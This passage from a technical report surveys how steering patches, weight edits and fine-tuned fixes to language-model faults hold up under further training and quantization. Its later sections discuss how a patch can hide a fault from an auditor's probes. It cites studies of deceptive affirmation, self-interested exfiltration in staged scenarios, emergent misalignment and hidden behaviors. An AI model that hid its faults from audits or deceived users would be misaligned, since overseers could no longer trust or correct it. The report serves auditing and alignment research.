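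SOLAR's brevity result is harder to dismiss because the patch's effect disappeared completely. Its answers went from 72.1 tokens with the patch to 128.2 after SFT, slightly longer than before the patch. Glass and colleagues conclude that a patch fades when the training data works against it, and the averages fit that conclusion. But few examples in SOLAR's training data directly opposed brevity, so a developer can't assume that a patch is safe because the new data looks neutral.

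### What the same training does to unpatched models

Training can change a behavior even in a model without a patch, so Glass and colleagues gave some of the same training to the original models. SFT raised their average refusal rate only from 90% to 94%, so the patched models' jump from 6% to 61% came from the patch weakening. RLHF shortened the original models' answers from 107.8 tokens to 95.9, still far longer than the patched models' 59.4.

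Comparing patched models with these unpatched controls after the same training is a stricter test than the preservation score. Before RLHF, the patched model's answers were on average 47.1 tokens shorter than the unpatched model's. After RLHF, they were 36.5 tokens shorter, or 77% of the original difference. The preservation score is higher, at 1.03, because it includes the shortening that RLHF produces by itself.

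SOLAR's refusal patch does better under the stricter comparison. SFT raised the unpatched model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the patched model ended at 62%. The patch therefore still lowered refusals by 17 percentage points, about 30% of its original 56-point effect, even though its preservation score was below zero. The controls did not cover answer length after SFT, so some of the Llama models' high brevity scores may come from SFT shortening their answers, with or without a patch.

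### Measuring what is left of the edit

Glass and colleagues tested whether refusals return because fine-tuning undoes the edit. They compared three versions of each edited matrix: the original *W*, the patched *W*′ and the fine-tuned *W*″.

Their first measure uses *d*ᵀ*W*, a row of numbers that gives how strongly each input makes the matrix write along the steering direction *d*. In the earlier example, *d* was (0.6, 0.8) and the columns of *W* were (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), so *d*ᵀ*W* is (2, 0). The first input writes 2 units of the feature and the second writes none. Full projection changes the row to (0, 0). Vector recovery is the share of the row's lost length that training restores:

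recovery = (‖*d*ᵀ*W*″‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*′‖) / (‖*d*ᵀ*W*‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*′‖)

Suppose fine-tuning changes the row from (0, 0) to (0.02, 0.2). Its length is now about 0.2, compared with 2 originally, so recovery is about 10%. But nearly all of the change affects the second input, which never wrote the feature. The first input has regained only 0.02 of its original 2 units, or 1%.

A second measure counts only changes that undo the edit. Let *E* = *W*′ − *W* be the edit and *U* = *W*″ − *W*′ the change made by fine-tuning. Then

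reversal = −⟨*U*, *E*⟩ / ‖*E*‖²

where ⟨*U*, *E*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Reversal is 0 if training leaves the edit alone and 1 if it cancels the edit exactly. In the example it is 1%.

Across the 20 combinations of model, patch and training method, recovery in the weights averaged 0.4% and stayed below 2%. Reversal averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79% for SOLAR's refusal patch after SFT, where refusals had fully returned. The amount of behavior that returned did not correlate significantly with recovery in the weights (*r* = 0.23).

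Training changed what the matrices write along the steering direction *d* by 1.21% relative to the original weights, compared with 0.55% along a random direction. But this change bore little resemblance to the pattern the edit had removed. The cosine between the two averaged 0.071 in the six runs with full projection and is about 0.1 in the example above.

A fine-tuned model could therefore retain more than 99% of the edit and still refuse as often as it did before the patch. Developers can only tell whether the patch works by testing the model's behavior.

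If fine-tuning changes a typical direction by about half a percent, it is unlikely to rebuild one that an edit has removed entirely, so the low reversal is not very surprising. Fine-tuning probably wouldn't reverse other large edits either. More importantly, these small changes to the weights were enough to bring back most of the refusals.

### How refusals could return with the edit in place

Glass and colleagues suggest that the models developed other ways to produce refusals, which the edit does not affect. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, calls these "alternate pathways". The weight measurements are consistent with this idea but don't establish it, because the researchers did not trace what produced the new refusals. They also measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, so they would have missed it if later layers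 had become more sensitive to whatever trace of the direction remained.

A direct test would project the same direction out of the fine-tuned model's activations as it runs. If the model still refused, that would show its refusals no longer depend on that direction. Glass and colleagues expect the refusals to continue but did not run the test.

A more specific possibility is that the refusal direction itself moves during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on a mixture of logical reasoning and general conversation. They recomputed the refusal direction at intervals and compared it with the original using cosine similarity. The direction drifted throughout training, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output of all three models. An edit that blocks the old direction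 could therefore stay intact while the model refuses along a new one. This remains a guess, because Du and colleagues did not test patched models.

### From refusals to other faults

Refusal is a useful stand-in for a learned fault such as flattery or a verbal tic, because in each case earlier training instilled the behavior and the patch only suppresses it. Refusals returned after training on data in which only about one answer in a thousand was a refusal. A fault can easily be that common in new data, especially if the developer reuses a model's own outputs, which is how OpenAI's creature words entered the training examples for GPT-5.5. Developers should therefore search new data for the fault before fine-tuning a patched model, even if the fault seems rare.

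Glass and colleagues did not vary the number of refusals or repeat the training without them, so the experiment does not show that 0.1% is a threshold, or even that those refusals were responsible. Ordinary answers alone might have restored some of the behavior, as they apparently did with SOLAR's long answers.

Refusal may also be unusually easy to restore, since developers train it deliberately and across many topics. A tic the model picked up by accident might return more slowly. Glass and colleagues tested only one example each of safety behavior and style, so they warn against concluding that safety behavior is generally more fragile.

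They chose full fine-tuning as a worst case. They expect LoRA to leave the edit at least as intact, because it has less freedom to change the weights, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, the change in behavior might not last, since in their experiments the original behavior returned while the edit was almost untouched.

### Keeping an old vector for an updated model

Fine-tuning cannot alter a steering vector stored separately from the model's weights, but it may change the model enough that the vector no longer suits it. The easiest option is to keep using the vector and test whether it still works.

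Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, then applied the vectors to close relatives of that model with the same number and size of layers. The most relevant cases for a developer are those where the vectors came from a base model and the recipient was a further-trained version of it. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. Its last column shows the gain from the base model's vectors as a share of the gain from vectors trained on the recipient itself.

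| Recipient | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −1% |

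The old vectors usually helped, but they lost more of their effect in models specialized for mathematics than in those trained to follow instructions. Vectors moved between two specialized versions can also do harm. Those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.8 to 34.8. That is −34% of the gain from the Instruct model's own vectors, but the percentage exaggerates a one-point drop because that gain was only about three points.

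The two Llama rows use the same recipient and the same borrowed vectors. The vectors achieved 74% of the possible gain with the base model's prompt format and none with the chat format, so part of the apparent transfer may have come from helping the model handle an unfamiliar format. Sinii and colleagues found a similarly simple effect when they trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector mainly made the answer begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

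These vectors added a skill, whereas the one in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to correcting a fault. It steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model away from needlessly rechecking its own reasoning. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues extracted the vector from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and applied it unchanged to two other reasoning models with the same architecture. The table gives the average number of words per answer that signal reflection, such as "wait" or "verify", and accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

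| Model | Reflection words, no patch | Reflection words, patched | Accuracy, no patch (%) | Accuracy, patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 39.1 | 10.7 | 60.8 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 76.9 | 39.8 | 66.2 | 81.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 35.1 | 14.5 | 72.6 | 81.2 |

The vector removed 73% of the reflection words in the source model, 48% in Nemotron and 59% in DeepScaleR. This is encouraging for patches that target narrow habits, though Nemotron still used as many of these words with the patch as the source model did without it. The accuracy gains may partly reflect the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that rechecks less is more likely to finish within the limit. Zhuang and colleagues did not compute new vectors for the other two models, so it is unclear how much better those would have worked.

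### When steering fails in a close relative

A larger change in training can make a model much harder to steer. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* studies cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason at length from a stronger model's outputs.

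For the three kinds of bias that affected the models most, changing the strength and sign of steering moved the first model's share of biased answers smoothly from 31% to 69%. In the reasoning model, the same procedure moved the share by at most 5 percentage points at any of four layers, with no consistent trend. A linear classifier could still identify the biased cases using the reasoning model's activations.

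Liu and Sreedhar did not recalibrate the steering strength for the second model, so it may have been too weak. They say that adjusted strengths, steering at more layers or other methods might still work. Even so, their result means that a developer can't validate an old vector just by checking that the updated model's activations still separate along it.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) supports this warning with a broader comparison. It translates directions from one model's activations into another's using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Translated probes, which detect a concept, kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy available in the new model. In 11 of 12 model pairs, translated steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their accuracy.

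Without such a map, a vector is of little use outside its own model family. *CogBias* (2026) found that directions for the same biases in Llama and Qwen were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01. Models that start training separately don't generally share the same coordinates, so the two could represent bias in similar ways but along unrelated directions.

### Computing the vector again

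The safer choice is to build a new vector from the updated model, as Glass and colleagues recommend for separate patches. This requires the original contrasting examples and a test of the behavior, so a developer should keep both with the patch. The developer also has to search again for a layer and strength and retest for side effects.

The drift that Du and colleagues measured suggests doing this even after a short fine-tune, because the refusal direction moved fastest at the start. A developer who controls the training can also try to limit the drift. Du and colleagues did so by adding a penalty whenever training changed an activation's component along the refusal direction *r*:

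loss = ordinary loss + α × (change in *r*ᵀ*h*)

The penalty depends on the size of the change, regardless of direction, and applies at every layer. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the method typically reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new task. With α at 1 or 2, it protected safety further, but the model learned the task less well. The same penalty might keep a vector against flattery valid, but the tests covered only refusal.

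A new vector may still be less precise than the old one. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that overall scores hid. The paper suggests this happens because fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions, so different behaviors overlap more. After an update, a developer therefore needs to check which answers the patch changes as well as how much the main score moves.

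### Quantization

Operators often shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 (INT8) or 4 (NF4) instead of 16. Quantization involves no new training data, but rounding the weights changes every activation slightly, so a steering vector could lose accuracy.

Lowering a model's numerical precision usually changes its steering vectors only slightly. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed vectors for sentiment and reasoning length in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit vectors.

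They then compared how much mathematical accuracy the models lost at each precision when steering changed sentiment by the same amount. On average, the three models lost 1.0 percentage point less at 8 bits than at 16 bits, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 more. This interval is within the 3-point margin they had set for calling the two equivalent. At 4 bits, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 more, which was too wide to tell whether the loss was equivalent to that at 16 bits.

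The necessary strength also changed only moderately, to between 0.74 and 1.12 times its 16-bit value. A developer who kept the old strength would apply about 0.9 to 1.35 times the right amount. Gröger and colleagues found that their trained vectors kept at least 90% of their effect over a similar range. A patch that shortens answers tolerates less error in strength. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, steering could shorten reasoning by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly became empty. Quantization did not cause this collapse or greatly change the point at which it occurred, but a patch set close to the limit needs retesting after any change to the model.

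*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) provides more useful evidence for a developer who wants to quantize a patched model without rebuilding the patch. Makarov steered two models of about 2 billion parameters away from toxic language, using the difference of means and more complex methods that combine several vectors. He computed some patches from the full-precision model and others from the 4-bit model.

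In 24 comparisons at 4 bits, the old patches never left significantly more toxicity than the new ones. Based on the 95% intervals, any extra toxicity was at most 14% of what remained after ordinary difference-of-means steering. At the highest strength, that steering removed 76–85% of the toxicity, so the extra toxicity would be at most about 3% of the original level.

Quantization can also make the model itself worse. In Makarov's tests, converting to 4 bits raised the toxicity of one unpatched model by 12%. The other model's toxicity rose by 8%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits without any steering. If a patched model performs badly after quantization, testing the quantized model without the patch can help show whether the vector is responsible.

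Both quantization studies used separate patches. An embedded patch could be more vulnerable because it consists of changes to the weights, and rounding can erase small changes. For example, if the nearest available values were 0.0 and 0.1, a weight of 0.02 would become 0.0 whether or not the patch had raised it to 0.04. Glass and colleagues did not test quantization, but they cite Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that quantization restored knowledge that models had been made to forget. A developer who embeds a patch should therefore test the behavior in the quantized version that users will run.

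## Whether weight edits and trained fixes survive further fine-tuning

Weight edits and fine-tuned corrections are stored in the same matrices as an embedded patch, so later training can weaken them too. Most of the evidence on weight edits comes from edits to facts. A few studies from 2026 test corrections to behavior, and they report that further training removes anywhere from almost none to almost all of the correction.

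### Edited facts after more training

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND to change 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, mostly commonsense questions. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

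Their headline figures cover MEMIT and AlphaEdit on three models. Full fine-tuning removed an average of 38.1% of the edits' success, DoRA 29.9% and LoRA 28.7%. These are relative losses:

loss = (success before fine-tuning − success after) / success before

In one case, AlphaEdit inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 2 with a 93.2% success rate. Later LoRA training lowered the rate to 50.5%, a relative loss of 46%.

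The results behind these averages vary widely between models. Full fine-tuning removed 4.5% of the edits' success in GPT-J, 35.4% in GPT-2 XL and 74.4% in Llama 2. Of the training methods tested, it did the least damage to edits in GPT-J and by far the most in Llama 2, so the averages don't show that LoRA is generally safer for edits. The training data also matters. In the cases compared, fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, left success rates up to 14.3 percentage points lower than fine-tuning on commonsense questions did.

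In a few cases the edits held up or improved. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3.4 points. One edit was supposed to make a model say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English. The edited model answered "United States", and it answered "English" only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made in one batch can interfere with each other, and that fine-tuning sometimes erases the interfering edit. The average success rate can therefore stay stable while some edits fail and others start to work.

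Fine-tuning that erased an edit did not always restore the original answer. One edit changed the model's answer about where a man worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. In the examples the researchers read, edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while edits to rare words tended to disappear.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

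Fine-tuning generally weakened AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit placing its edits in a null space where changes barely affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits without penalty.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and the researchers did not test it directly. Suppose the old keys all lie along (1, 0), so that AlphaEdit stores its edit in the second column of a matrix. A training token with the input (5, 0) gives a gradient of zero in that column, because each row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. Simple gradient descent on such tokens would not change the edit. LoRA could still damage it, because the matrix *A* normally starts with random numbers, so *BA* can change the output along directions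 the training data never uses. Training can also change earlier layers, so that the edited subject produces a different key and no longer triggers the edit.

Measurements of the activations fit the idea that fine-tuning overwhelms the edits. Fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing had, and in a nearly perpendicular direction, much as Glass and colleagues found in the weights of their steered models. The edits that fine-tuning erased had also changed the activations less than the edits that lasted.

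### Edited facts and original facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in pretraining, so a fair test compares edited facts with unedited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025) made this comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 50 edited facts and 100 original facts that the model had known with some confidence. They filtered the later training data to remove text that could contradict the edits or reinforce the original facts.

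They tried three ways of changing one fact at a time in Llama-3-8B. ROME, the predecessor of MEMIT, edits a single layer. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a separate network to produce edits. The third method was ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The table gives the percentage of edited facts that the model still produced after SFT on general instructions.

| Method | Edited facts | Original facts |
|---|---|---|
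| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

The SFT weakened MALMEN's edits more than it weakened the original facts, although the two look equally durable. The edited facts were at 100% before the SFT, whereas the original facts had already fallen to about 80% when the researchers made the edits.

A model's confidence in an edit is a poor predictor of how long the edit will last. In GPT-2 XL, edited answers started with a probability above 99% and original facts with about 60%, yet the original facts survived better. One ROME edit made the model complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" at a probability of 99.2%. After less than half an epoch of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, that probability had fallen to 29.7%. After two epochs, the most likely answer was "Intel", and the correct answer, "Microsoft", was not among the top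 three.

Wen and Zhang suggest that facts learned in pretraining last because the model sees them in many wordings and stores them across many layers, while an edit uses one wording and a few layers. ROME's edits held up best when the later training consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits.

### Freezing the edited layers

Fine-tuning only the unedited layers of a model can damage edits more than fine-tuning all the layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. Edit success was 98% after they trained all the layers, 72% after they trained only the unedited layers, and 66% after they trained only the edited ones. They argue that a fact depends on several layers working together, and that each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained.

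The 98% is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the same number of AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, on the same set of facts, had a success rate of 66% after LoRA training of all layers and 61% after DoRA. Compared with those figures, 72% would mean that not fine-tuning the edited layers helped slightly.

Wen and Zhang found that freezing layers clearly helped edits survive. They edited an early layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th. The edited facts survived just as well as the original ones. When they instead trained five neighboring layers at a time, the edits suffered most if those five were centered on the edited layer. Part of the disagreement may come from the layers before the edit. Training every unedited layer can change the subject's key at the edited layer, while fine-tuning only the last layers leaves it unchanged.

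Freezing layers makes the model learn the new task more slowly and leaves it less capacity to learn it. It also does little for a developer whose customers do the fine-tuning, since those customers can train whichever layers they like.

### Corrections made by fine-tuning

Research on whether trained fixes last began with safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety training, but they did not establish how much of a narrower correction would survive. Newer studies measure this for specific behaviors, including some close to flattery.

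Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models not to change their answers because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods, all of which train the model to respond the same way with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned the corrected models on general instructions for 125 steps. On Gemma-2-2B, the four fixes appeared to lose 19% to 45% of their effect.

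However, the same fine-tuning also made the original model follow hints more often, so part of the apparent loss was probably a general effect of the training. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original model's increase, they could not distinguish the loss on Gemma from random variation between training runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest remaining loss was 16%, and its uncertainty range also included zero. But on kinds of hint that the fixes had not been trained on, some of the fixed models worsened more than the original did.

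Merging a LoRA fix into a model's weights can also change its effect, even without further training. When Gupta and colleagues merged their LoRA matrices into weights stored in a common 16-bit format, the results for 48 of 51 trained models shifted by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. A developer should therefore test the merged model, even if the model passed with the matrices kept separate.

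Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to stop affirming things they knew to be false. In most training cases, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, and the user stated a mistaken belief. One of their methods trains the model to give the same answer under this pressure as it gives without it. The table shows the percentage of questions for which an automatic check found the false claim in at least one of three answers.

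| Stage | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 71.1 | 63.1 |
| After the fix | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| After 100 further steps on honest answers | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| After 10 further steps on deceptive answers | 78.8 | 80.6 |

The fix kept about 98% of its effect after further fine-tuning on honest examples, but lost all of it after fine-tuning on deceptive ones. The honest examples were an easy test because they were the model's own truthful answers to related questions. The deceptive examples covered only ten questions, and the researchers measured the result on different ones.

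Those ten examples had much less effect on models without the fix, introducing the behavior on only 44% and 31% of the questions where the two original models had not already shown it. The corrected models therefore seem to have kept the old tendency in a suppressed form. Tang and Khanna found that the models still detected the pressure and that the fix mainly counteracted it in the late layers, an effect that a few training steps could cancel. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads that carry a hint to the answer were still in use after training, and that resetting them corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors. Fine-tuning may thus leave as much of the mechanism behind a fault in place as steering does.

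Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of a trained fix. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, which they measured in staged scenarios involving murder and exfiltration. They then fine-tuned the models on Qwen's own answers to general prompts. At the worst point, a model originally trained only on example answers had lost 88% of the improvement, while one first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

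Several differences could explain why this fix faded when Tang and Khanna's did not, though neither study separates them. Tang and Khanna's later training was short and covered questions related to the fix, whereas de la Fuente and Conmy used general prompts. Tang and Khanna's models also learned the fix from their own answers, while Qwen learned it from answers that Claude Opus had written, which may have pulled it further from its usual way of responding.

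### Making a trained fix last

De la Fuente and Conmy found that the order of training matters. Their fix on its own lowered Qwen's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, from about 70% to 48%. Training Qwen afterwards on its own answers to general prompts restored the score to 71%, but misbehavior rose to 41%, about its level before the fix. When they mixed 2,956 such answers with the 9,963 corrective examples from the start, the score was 69% and misbehavior stayed at 4%. The mixture also helped the fix survive later training. Developers who add ordinary examples to protect a model's abilities would therefore do better to include them during the correction than after it.

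Giving a model the relevant data even earlier may help more. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained them on a specialty such as music, then fine-tuned them on another subject such as chemistry. Some models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. With enough music training, all the models were about equally good at music before the chemistry stage, but those with early exposure had forgotten less after it.

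This held even when every model saw the same total amount of music data. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the specialist stage, but better after the later chemistry training. A developer who chooses between fixes by testing them right after training could therefore pick the one that fades faster. Someone repairing a finished model can't change its pretraining, but they can use two other techniques that Feng and colleagues found gave further gains. These are replay, which mixes earlier data into the specialist training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Feng and colleagues measured how well the models predicted specialist text, so it remains to be shown that these techniques also preserve a change in behavior.

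Varied training examples may also make a fix more durable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that training on repeated solutions to mathematics problems makes a LoRA fix fragile under later training, even when it is initially as accurate as one trained on fresh solutions. Brief training on chat answers brought the skill back, so it had not been entirely lost. For a correction to flattery, this suggests writing many different corrected answers instead of repeating a small set.

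Developers can also train a fix to resist deliberate attempts to undo it. Tang and Khanna simulated such an attack at every step of the correction and trained the model to stay honest afterwards. Fine-tuning QwQ-32B on ten deceptive examples then raised its rate of false claims to only about 4%. The protection failed against 25 examples, and each training step took ten times as much compute. The model also became worse at following harmless system prompts.

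### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table compares these results with those from Glass and colleagues for embedded steering patches. Each figure is the share of the original effect or success rate that remained after further fine-tuning, not corrected for how the same training changes a model without the fix.

| Fix | Further training | Share left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded patch against refusals | SFT with about 0.1% refusals | 31 |
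| Embedded patch for short answers | The same SFT | 73 |
| MEMIT and AlphaEdit facts | Commonsense questions, full fine-tuning | 62 |
| MEMIT and AlphaEdit facts | Commonsense questions, LoRA | 71 |
| ROME facts | SFT on general instructions | 37 |
| Training against misleading hints, Gemma | 125 steps on general instructions | 55–81 |
| Training against deceptive answers | 100 steps on honest answers | 98 |
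| Training against self-interested misbehavior | The model's own answers to general prompts | 12 at worst |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show that trained fixes are both the best and the worst. An edited fact has one correct answer, so the edit fails if fine-tuning makes another word even slightly more likely than that answer. A model trained not to flatter can become somewhat more flattering and still count as mostly corrected.

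The scoring rule can greatly change the measured loss. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA training lowered success by 30.1 percentage points on one set of facts, where the model had to produce the new answer, and by 4.8 on another, where the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. Relative loss also ignores how often the model gave the desired answer before the edit. If an edit raised that rate from 20% to 95%, losing the entire benefit would count as a loss of only 79%. The two scores for steering patches aren't directly comparable either, because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%, while answer length has no such limit.

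The models and the later training differ too. Full fine-tuning had little effect on edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2, and this gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table. Tang and Khanna's fix would move from the top of the table to the bottom if the further training had used ten deceptive examples. Whether the new data contains the fault may therefore matter more than the kind of fix.

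Wen and Zhang come closest to directly comparing weight editing with fine-tuning, since they changed the same facts in the same model and used the same data for further fine-tuning. Facts changed by fine-tuning one layer lasted better than those changed with ROME and worse than those changed with MALMEN. But ROME changed layer 6, fine-tuning changed layer 1 and MALMEN changed the last few layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference. They did not test steering or habits. Glass and colleagues did not train any model to show the behavior they had produced by steering, which they list as a limitation.

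### An experiment that would allow a ranking

A fair comparison would start with several models that share one fault, such as flattery or a trained goblin habit. Researchers would correct separate copies of each model with an embedded patch, a separate patch, a weight edit such as Steer2Edit, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They would build every fix from the same examples and adjust each one to reduce the fault by the same amount, within the same limit on side effects. Otherwise a fix might appear durable only because it started out stronger or had done more damage.

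Every copy would then receive identical further training, along with a copy that had no fix. The researchers would repeat this with different amounts of the fault in the new data, such as none, 0.1% and 1%. Glass and colleagues recommend varying the data in this way for refusals. If the fault occurs at rate *a* without the fix and *b* with it, and further training changes these rates to *e* and *c*, then

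survival = (*e* − *c*) / (*a* − *b*)

For example, if a fix lowers flattery from 60% to 10%, and after more training the rates are 64% without the fix and 30% with it, the fix's effect has shrunk from 50 points to 34. Survival is therefore 34/50, or 68%. The ordinary preservation score would be 60%, because it counts the general rise in flattery as a failure of the fix. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

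The separate patch needs two tests, one with the old vector and one with a vector recomputed from the updated model. Recomputing the vector is a repair, so the trained fixes should get one too, such as a short round of training on the original corrective examples. The researchers could then compare how much effort each fix takes to maintain. For a developer who updates a model every few months, that matters more than how long an untouched fix would last. If all the fixes survived fine-tuning on clean data but failed when the data contained examples of the fault, developers would gain more from filtering the data than from replacing a steering patch with retraining.

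## Whether a patch hides the defect from later audits

A fix that only hides a fault can mislead whoever takes over the model, fine-tunes it or reuses its answers as training data.

An audit can miss a patched fault because the patched model behaves well on the audit's tests, because the patch alters the activations the auditor examines, or because the auditor tests a different version of the model from the one people use. No published experiment appears to have audited the same model with and without a steering patch to see whether the patch concealed a known fault, so the case that patches hide faults rests partly on inference from how they work. The nearest evidence comes from studies that used steering as an auditing tool or looked for hidden faults in fine-tuned and edited models.

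### How each fix could hide a fault

To test the model without a fix, an auditor has to undo the fix. This is easiest when the fix is a separate patch or LoRA. Otherwise, the auditor needs the original weights or a saved copy of the change. The table lists the likely risks of each fix, inferred from where it acts.

| Fix | Good behavior on tests | Altered internal signals | Audited and deployed versions differ |
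|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steering patch | Likely on inputs like those used to build it | From the steered layer onward | Easily, because the weights don't contain the patch |
| Embedded steering | The same | In every edited layer and those after it | Only if several sets of weights exist |
| Weight edit | Likely on the edited question, less so on related ones | Mainly on inputs that trigger the edit | Only if several sets of weights exist |
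| Fine-tuning | Likely on inputs like the corrective examples | Possibly in every layer | If LoRA stays separate and someone leaves it out |

Whether a probe can still detect the fault depends on the type of patch. In the earlier example, the faulty activation had 2 units of the feature and the healthy one had none. Suppose an auditor's probe flags anything above 1. If a patch subtracts 2 units from every activation, the faulty one falls to 0 and the healthy one to −2, so the probe flags neither. But the two are still 2 units apart, and a new probe trained on the patched model could separate them. Projection sets both to 0, so no probe along that direction can tell them apart. Real activations have thousands of other directions, some of which may still reveal the fault.

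An auditor who knows about a separate patch can also examine the layers before it. For the same text, a patch at layer 20 does not change the activations in layers 1 to 19. Embedded projection normally changes every layer, so there are usually no unmodified layers to examine.

When a patch is separate from the model's weights, auditors can easily test the wrong version. If they download the weights, they test the model without the patch and may report a fault that users of the hosted product never see. If they test the hosted product instead, they may clear a model whose fault will reappear wherever the patch is missing. OpenAI's goblin rule had a similar limit, since it covered only Codex.

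### Passing one test while failing another

Herbster and colleagues ran the closest thing to an audit before and after a steering patch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then steered it with their honesty vector, built from the original model. The table shows honesty on the MASK benchmark and the rate of misaligned answers on a separate set of questions.

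| Version of the model | Honest on MASK (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned, activations moved to target | 79.4 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned, activations reflected | 74.6 | 20.8 |

The steered model scored better than the original on MASK, but more than a fifth of its other answers were still misaligned. An auditor who saw only the patched model and tested only its honesty would have missed a serious fault. The experiment shows that an audit shouldn't rely on the measure the patch was designed to improve. It doesn't show that steering made the fault harder to detect, because steering reduced the misaligned answers and an ordinary test still found the rest.

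### Steering that exposes hidden behavior

Steering can also help auditors. The main evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

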